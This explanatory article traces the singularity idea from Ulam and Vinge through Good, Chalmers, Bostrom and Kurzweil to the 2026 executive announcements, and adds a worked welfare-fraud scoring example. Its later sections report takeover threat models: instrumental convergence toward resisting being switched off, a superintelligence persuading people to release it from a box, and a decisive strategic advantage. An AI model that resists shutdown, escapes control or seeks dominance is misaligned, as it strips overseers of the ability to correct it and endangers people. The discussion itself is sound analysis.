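# The technological singularity and the argument that it distracts from present harms of automated decisions

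## What are the singularity and automated decision systems?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which humans can no longer predict or control technological change, usually because machines have surpassed human intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether it will ever come, and in 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that it had begun. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Banks and public agencies have used such software for decades. Some critics argue that talk of the singularity draws attention, money and regulation away from the harm that these systems already do.

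### From an obituary to a forecast

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined, and its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down in a similar way.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to technology in 1958, in one sentence of a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was accelerating and changing human life, as if heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Later writers often credit the phrase to von Neumann, as in Telling the Future's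 *Is This the Singularity?*, a newsletter essay of October 2026. But Ulam was summarising a talk between two people, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. "Essential" may just have been a vivid adjective, or the phrase may have been meant in its mathematical sense. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point around which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, however near the point one looks, so getting closer gives no idea of what the value will be.

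Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, introduced those. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge knew of the conversation with von Neumann but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

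He argued by analogy. Animals adapt to their surroundings through natural selection, which takes many generations. People can picture the result of an action before they try it, so they solve problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would outpace people in the same way, and people's models for forecasting the future would stop working. Vinge thought such a mind might arise in several ways. A computer, or a large network together with its users, might become superhumanly intelligent; people might link themselves closely to computers; or biologists might improve the brain. The announcements of 2026 fall inside his window, but he based that window on his own sense of what would be surprising.

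### Three ideas under one name

Other writers broadened the term further. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted its users into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim for each.

Accelerating change is the idea that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. On this view, change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form of the idea holds that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology will arrive. The reference page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, associates this school with the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

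The event horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim, which comes from Vinge, is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to predict its moves, and by the same reasoning would have to be superhumanly intelligent to predict what a superhuman intelligence would do.

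The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would start a self-sustaining chain of improvements. In the strong version of the claim, each gain in intelligence leads on average to more than one further gain of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and capability rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

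The three core claims are broadly compatible. Acceleration brings smarter-than-human machines sooner, and their arrival would make the future stranger and progress faster. The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends the historical curve of computing power per dollar to 2099. If machines become smarter than people before then, a believer in the event horizon must call every later point on the curve a guess, since no human can foresee the world it describes. A believer in the intelligence explosion must call the curve too slow, because human researchers set its historical pace and would no longer be doing the research. The strong event horizon claim also rules out predicting an intelligence explosion, since the explosion would occur past the horizon. Accelerating change also fits poorly with the mathematical meaning of "singularity", because an exponential curve doesn't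 have one. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date.

So evidence for one of these ideas may not support another. For example, a steep growth curve supports accelerating change but doesn't show whether AI systems are improving themselves.

### The announcements of 2026

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported, from figures the company supplied, that since January incorporations through one of Stripe's services had more than doubled and new sign-ups had risen 50 percent on the year before. These figures bear only on accelerating change, because a boom in small firms that use AI tools could happen without any machine designing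 its successor. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July, but the post is too short to show which sense of the term he meant.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. He called it the moment that he and others "used to talk about at the lunch table". Journalists had to interpret this, and did so differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that he was claiming the technology could now improve itself, which is the mechanism of the intelligence explosion. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described the singularity as progress beyond people's ability to predict or control it, which is closer to the event horizon.

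Altman's earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), is a better guide. It mixes the two vocabularies in one sentence: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." ("Takeoff" means the rise of machine intelligence from about human level to far above it.) But the essay also forecasts what AI will do in particular years, which Altman could not do if he meant the horizon literally. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, notes a caveat in the essay. Altman saw only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, and he distinguished this from a system that updates its own code fully autonomously. Read alongside the essay, the podcast remark seems to mean that change is accelerating and AI has begun to help with AI research, which is a much weaker claim than an intelligence explosion.

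Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, lectured to finance officials on 17 October at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told them, according to the fullest account of the lecture, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure lets companies build more capable AI. This resembles Good's chain, except that human scientists remain part of it, each supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts.

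Clark's economic figure is modest for a singularity. The Reuters story carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) put potential American output at $44 trillion by 2030, against just over $30 trillion now, and Clark granted that this sounded outlandish. That implies growth of about 9 percent a year, which is far above the American norm but close to the rate China sustained for three decades. Kahn noted that Clark also cited Vinge for a definition of the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. In 1993, Vinge went further and expected forecasting to fail. Since Clark offers a GDP estimate for 2030, even a conditional one, he is talking about accelerating change, driven by a partial version of the explosion's feedback loop.

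Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded than either and spoke in May of "the foothills of the singularity".

Several researchers rejected the announcements. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, in effect ruling out accelerating change as a definition. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim, since Altman had recently forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems cannot keep learning as they work. He also compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where everything looks the same to the traveller after crossing the horizon.

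Bostrom's image is faithful to the event-horizon idea, but it shows that the idea is of little use as a test, because if the crossing feels like any other day, nobody can check an announcement that it has happened. Recursive self-improvement is a more promising test because, as Shivam pointed out, people can in principle find out whether a system is doing it. Two experts interviewed for TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) agreed on that test but disagreed about whether it had been met. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, thought it had, because Anthropic's Claude would write the next Claude with only peripheral human oversight. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, did not accept that conclusion. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* includes a complaint from the scientist Gary Marcus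 that none of the executives had defined the term. This seems fair to Musk but less fair to Clark, who at least described a mechanism.

### Superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence is now the usual name for the superhuman minds in Vinge's essay. The standard definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a person across all domains, and most writers treat it as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

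An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a collapse, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The term also covers risks unrelated to AI, such as the impact of a large enough asteroid.

The singularity is distinct from existential risk, though people often conflate them. The word "singularity" describes a pace of change or a loss of foresight and leaves the outcome open. Vinge counted physical extinction among the possibilities, while Altman expects the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive". In his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) published a short story that tries to imagine a positive singularity, and in Bangkok he spoke of great wealth and potentially great peril. A singularity could also turn out well for some people and badly for others, or leave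 a world that is hard to judge by present standards of good and bad. A global catastrophe could also happen without runaway growth, for example if a small group released a pathogen that a fairly limited AI system had helped it design. A person may therefore consider the singularity a fantasy and still worry about extinction.

### What an automated decision system does

Software can make decisions about people without any of this machinery. In an invented but typical case, staff at a welfare agency write a scoring rule to catch fraudulent claims for housing support. A claimant gets two points for changing address twice within a year, three for sharing a bank account with another claimant, and three if their stated earnings differ from their employer's figure by more than a tenth. At five points, the software suspends the payment and sends a letter asking for documents within fourteen days.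 One claimant leaves a shared flat, stays with a friend for a month and then finds a room. She also has a joint account with her sister, who is a claimant too. She scores five, and the software suspends her payment before any official has looked at her file.

That system adds numbers and compares the total with a threshold. It doesn't learn, and a clerk could do the same work on paper, more slowly. Many automated decision systems are this simple, such as a lender's cut-off on a credit score or a recruitment site's filter that rejects all applicants without a degree. They count as automated decision systems because of what they do to people, regardless of how sophisticated they are.

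The agency could instead train a model. It would give a program the records of several years of past investigations, and the program would find the weights that best separate the claims that investigators judged fraudulent from the rest. In logistic regression, a standard method, the estimated probability of fraud is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is a fact about the claim and each b is a weight that the program has fitted to the records. The output still meets a threshold that somebody picked. What differs is the origin of the weights: staff argued over the points in the scoring rule, whereas the fitted weights reflect whatever earlier investigators chose to look into and what they concluded.

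Either version can accuse many innocent people even when its measured performance is respectable. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system catches 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 86 percent of the people who get the letter would have done nothing wrong.

An official may review the score before the letter is sent. How much her review affects the outcome depends on how much time she has and how free she is to disagree. If she has two minutes for each file and must justify in writing every flag she overrules, the software largely decides the outcome, and the definition covers it. The definition also covers the newest technology, so a large language model that ranks job applications is an automated decision system, even if the company that built it also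 says that it is building a superintelligence.

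## How is an intelligence explosion supposed to work?

### A machine that designs machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

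The early steps follow from the definition, since a machine that was poor at designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. The last step is weaker. A machine that can design a better one might not do so, and even a long chain of better machines need not produce an intelligence explosion, because each might improve on its predecessor by a smaller margin until the series levels off. On the first doubt, Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

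In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. But he thought other factors better explained why people are not cleverer, such as the size of head a human body can carry, a limit that wouldn't apply to a machine. He called it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. This suggests that machines could go beyond human intelligence, but not how quickly each further step would come.

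Good also compared the machine with any one person, but large teams design real computers. A machine that is a better engineer than anyone on a team of 5,000 may still contribute less than the whole team. The word "far" in his definition is meant to cover this, but he didn't say how far would be enough.

A separate premise concerns the cost of going beyond human intelligence. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He had made the same argument in his 1962 essay, where he said that going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply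 the expense many times, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He offered no measurements for either claim. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, so he clearly underestimated the difficulty of the early steps, but that mistake doesn't settle how difficult the later steps are.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition when they quote the passage. It determines whether people can safely hand over the work of invention, but not whether the explosion happens, which Good expected either way. The condition is also close to circular, because the machine would have to be cooperative before it would tell people how to make it so. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*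 (1959), Good had written more bluntly that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

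### What each generation must pass on

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three labels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

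1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.

The conclusion is that AI++ will arrive before too long. Chalmers qualified each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

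Chalmers argued for the first premise that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He also argued that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Others hold that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine without an inner life could still transform the world if its outputs were good enough.

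Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

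Chalmers identified the assumption behind Good's reasoning for the third premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, the latest is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which a first gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains never stop, but their total never exceeds about 21 percent. Good's paragraph establishes only that machines design better machines, which is true in both cases.

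Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, the ways in which intelligence might fail to amplify itself. He replied that small differences in human ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is not very persuasive, because Turing built on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, and a large gap between two people at one time doesn't show whether the gap between successive generations of machines would grow or shrink. The thesis received surprisingly little scrutiny at the time. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on it.

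Saying that one machine is "10 percent more intelligent" than another also presupposes a scale. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article does define them, but each definition relies on a measure of intelligence, and Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. He therefore offered a version that does not use the concept of intelligence. It needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first, such as skill at scientific reasoning. If the two are unconnected, programming ability could explode without any improvement in scientific reasoning. Chalmers thought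 such a link was more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

Some of Chalmers's defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational: people might decide not to build such machines, governments might forbid them, or the machines might be disinclined to create successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely. When he raised the possibility of government prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the United States would not try, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to build such machines first.

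The phrase "absent defeaters" could make the argument trivial, since anything will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoided this by counting as defeaters only things that stop a system from using a capacity it has. But he admitted that the line is blurry for resources. An AI+ might work out how to train a better successor but need ten times as much computing power as exists in the world. If the shortage counts as a defeater, it doesn't refute Chalmers's third premise, which applies only without defeaters. If it means that the system lacked the capacity, the premise is false. There is no explosion in either case, so a reader could accept every premise and still not expect one.

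### Effort against difficulty

Chalmers asked whether there would be superintelligence, while Nick Bostrom (2014) was more concerned with how long the transition would take. In *Superintelligence*, he drew a curve of the most advanced machine's ability over time and marked three levels. The lowest is the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with access to the information and technology of a developed country. Above it is the civilization baseline, the combined ability of all humanity. Strong superintelligence is far higher still. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches strong superintelligence. Both baselines stay fixed at their 2014 level, so improvements in people don't move them. The civilization baseline also fills a gap in Good's definition, since it compares the machine with all of humanity together.

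Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to train experts, test different approaches, organise campaigns and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years. People could use existing institutions but would have little time to create new ones, and a small group might keep the development secret. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Hardly anyone could respond, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

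He admitted that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He nevertheless thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, and he organised his reasons around a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so the higher it is, the less improvement the same effort yields. Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative", because nobody has specified units for any of its terms. The equation nearly defines recalcitrance, since anyone who knew the optimisation power and the rate of improvement could calculate it. Predictions therefore have to come from separate claims about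 how optimisation power and recalcitrance behave.

His claim about optimisation power centres on what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. If human engineers contribute ten units of effort a year and the system contributes one, doubling the system's productivity raises total effort from 11 units to 12, or by 9 percent. Once the system contributes 100 units, the same doubling raises the total from 110 to 210, or by 91 percent. Making the system better therefore does little to speed up its improvement before the crossover, but well after it, the rate of improvement rises almost in proportion to the system's productivity.

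Bostrom argues that recalcitrance may fall just as a machine reaches human level, though one might expect the opposite. His clearest case is brain emulation. The first emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines and major advances in imaging. Improving it afterwards would be mostly a software problem, because programmers could, for example, add neurons to one region of the cortex and see what happened. For other kinds of AI, he suggested that programmers might lack only one key insight, whose discovery would take a machine from below human level to far above it. He also imagined a system with a specialised problem-solver and a general reasoner. The reasoner improves for years without visible effect, because the specialised part still gives better answers. When the reasoner overtakes it, the whole system suddenly begins to improve at the reasoner's pace. People may also underrate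 progress below human level because they place a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two might be almost indistinguishable on a wider scale.

A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading-group discussion of the book, pointed out that the last two of these arguments explain how an observer could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why recalcitrance would be low. The missing-insight argument could apply to any project, and large projects rarely turn out to depend on a single missing insight.

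The same discussion took up another of Bostrom's reasons, that a human-level machine could quickly read the internet and acquire more hardware. One participant asked why it would not already have done both before reaching human level. This objection is stronger now, because developers train language models on a large part of the public web from the start. Another objection was that promising projects in many fields attract more money and staff without ever reaching the crossover, where a project contributes as much to its own improvement as the outside world does.

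Bostrom expected recalcitrance to rise eventually, once programmers had used up the easy improvements available after the first emulations. He compared the changes in difficulty to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, becomes harder in the middle and gets easier again when few pieces remain. So the argument for a fast takeoff requires only a period of low recalcitrance long enough for the machine to become far more capable than people.

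### When growth becomes a singularity

A little mathematics shows how much depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder. Let I stand for the system's intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, and suppose that the system does all of its own improvement, so that optimisation power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is also proportional to I. If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, the rate is proportional to I². If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, the rate is proportional only to the square root of I. One equation covers all these cases:

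dI/dt = a·I^p

In the equation dI/dt = aI^p, dI/dt is the speed at which intelligence grows, a sets the pace, and p measures how strongly present intelligence affects further growth. If I starts at 1 and a is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 percent a year in every case. The solutions are (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2, where t is the time in years.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
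|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no value |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | no value |

The difference is clearest in how long I takes to double. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second takes 11.7, and each later one takes longer still. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p = 2, the first takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take exactly ten years in total. The curve therefore has a mathematical singularity at year ten. I grows past every finite number as that point approaches, and the equation gives no value there.

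No real machine could follow the curve to that point. The equation leaves out limits on energy, factories and signal speed, and some such limit must take hold before year ten. The divergence is a sign that the model fails there, not a forecast of infinite intelligence. The model also doesn't show how early it fails. Growth might flatten when I reaches 3, which would be unremarkable, or when it reaches a million.

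Chalmers discussed a purer example, the "speed explosion", which Yudkowsky described in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. If machines as capable as people do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. After twenty doublings, the next generation of hardware would have to go from idea to finished product in about a minute, which is too fast for a factory that has to etch and test physical chips. Chalmers accepted that physics imposes such limits, but argued that human brains are probably nowhere near them, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range before the growth stopped.

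Exponential growth, the case p = 1, never diverges, and no date on its curve is special. Over any ten years, I grows by a factor of 2.7, whether the period begins in year 0 or year 500. The exponential trends that Kurzweil extrapolates therefore need some further assumption to yield a singularity.

Accelerating growth is not enough for a singularity, either. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes a singularity hypothesis to be the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. All the curves in the table accelerate in the sense that they gain more each year than the year before, even the one for p = 0.5, whose percentage growth keeps falling. A historical discontinuity is also different from a mathematical one. If the quantity I doubled every month with p = 1, it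 would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which could be a discontinuity for the people living through it even though the curve has no singular point.

The curves are hard to tell apart early on. With p = 1.1, the equation diverges after 100 years, while with p = 1 it never does. But after nine years the two give 2.57 and 2.46, and any realistic error in measuring intelligence would be larger than that difference. The value of p also depends on the choice of measure, which is the rescaling problem Chalmers raised. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, so a researcher who measured ability on a logarithmic scale would see steady progress where one using the original scale saw explosive growth. Whether research gets harder faster than AI can add to the effort is an empirical question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* tries to answer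 it for software.

### From a fast takeoff to danger

Nothing so far implies that an intelligence explosion would be bad, but one problem follows almost directly from its speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to deal with major challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. This would be a problem even if the superintelligence shared its makers' aims, because although it could help with some of the challenges, others would come before it existed.

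Bostrom worries that a single actor could become dominant, and in this model the growth of an early lead depends on p. If two projects follow the same curve a year apart and p = 1, the leader is always about 11 percent ahead. If p = 0.5, its advantage shrinks from 10 percent after the first year to 3 percent by year 50. If p = 2, the lead means little for most of the period but becomes overwhelming at the end. In year nine the leader is at 10 and its rival at 5, and at 9.9 years the leader has reached 100 and the rival only 9. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage".

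The calculation assumes that the rival cannot copy, buy or steal the leader's discoveries, which is more plausible over a weekend than over ten years. It also assumes that intelligence converts into power, but a system that is ten times better at mathematics doesn't necessarily control ten times as many factories or soldiers. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, lists as a separate premise that the system must have the cognitive and physical means to bring the earth's resources, including people, under its control.

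Even a machine with that much power might do no harm, so Bostrom needs two further premises about goals to conclude that an explosion could plausibly end in human extinction. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's abilities are largely independent of its final goals, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. For example, a machine whose only aim is to prove theorems and a machine whose only aim is to make steel both have reason to acquire more computers and to prevent anyone from switching them off. *Recursive self-improvement*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, notes that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro separately argued that self-improving systems would tend to share such intermediate aims.

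On these premises, a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Chalmers gave the example of a system that values scientific progress but is indifferent to human existence, and concluded that people could not expect to survive it in the long run.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason constrains values, a question close to the orthogonality thesis. David Hume held that it does not, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant is right, and if intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion, and superintelligent machines would presumably be benign. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Kant's notion of rationality may include morality, in which case a machine could be extremely good at achieving its aims without being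 rational in his sense.

Someone who accepts these premises about goals may still hope to control the machine. One proposal is to run it inside a simulated world from which nothing can escape. Chalmers thought this impossible, or at least pointless, because the machine is useful only if people learn something from it, and a superintelligence that communicates with people could work out how to persuade them to let it out. He was more hopeful about slowing the process. Engineers could design the first systems to be strongly averse to creating successors, then study them before deciding whether to build the next generation. That would slow a fast takeoff, but competition between companies or countries would work against it, as the West Point officers' reasoning suggests.

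One actor's lead could be dangerous even if Good's proviso held and the machine were perfectly docile. The people who gave it orders would then have the decisive advantage, and the outcome would depend on what they wanted. Good saw a version of this problem in 1962, although he was mainly concerned that rival machines might come into conflict. He proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves together.

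## Why does Kurzweil expect a singularity by 2045?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in accelerating change, bases his forecast mainly on the falling price of computing. He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045, and he has held to both dates since 2005.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to create the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next design. As computing gets cheaper, it also attracts more investment, which speeds up progress further.

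He expressed this as a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. If V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, then

dW/dt = kW,

so both grow exponentially, like the curve for p = 1 in the earlier table. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, and the solution is

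W = W₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The solution printed in the essay grows more slowly, because its exponent is proportional to t², but the curve Kurzweil fitted to historical data is a true double exponential. Like an ordinary exponential, a double exponential has no mathematical singularity.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits.

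Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off. Under his law, a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.

### How he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. The change would look like a rupture in history to anyone without a technologically enhanced brain.

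AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil's book reaches its date. He estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least as much capacity as all human brains combined. He does not think this will be profound enough to count as the singularity. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new machines to add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

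AI Impacts could not see why a billion was the right multiple, or why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't already be profoundly disruptive. The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough, but he expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by reverse-engineering it, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. He forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, replied that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to make further progress. Developers built the language models of the 2020s by training them on text rather than copying a scanned brain, so neither argument about neuroscience is very relevant to them.

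*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, keeps both dates. He still expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it can communicate by text indistinguishably from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. But he now puts the doubling time for computing per dollar at about sixteen months, up from about a year in the 2005 book. He also expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of his forecasts, quotes an earlier promise of a billionfold increase.

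The longer doubling time is hard to reconcile with the 2045 date. Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power added each year in the early 2030s ranged from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹, so reaching 10³⁵ by 2045 takes 20 to 30 doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five to eight months. At sixteen months each, those doublings would take 27 to 40 years, moving the date to between about 2060 and 2070. Spending far above $10¹² a year could make up some of the difference. The date in the 2005 book therefore depends on double exponential growth, because ordinary exponential growth at the present rate would be too slow.
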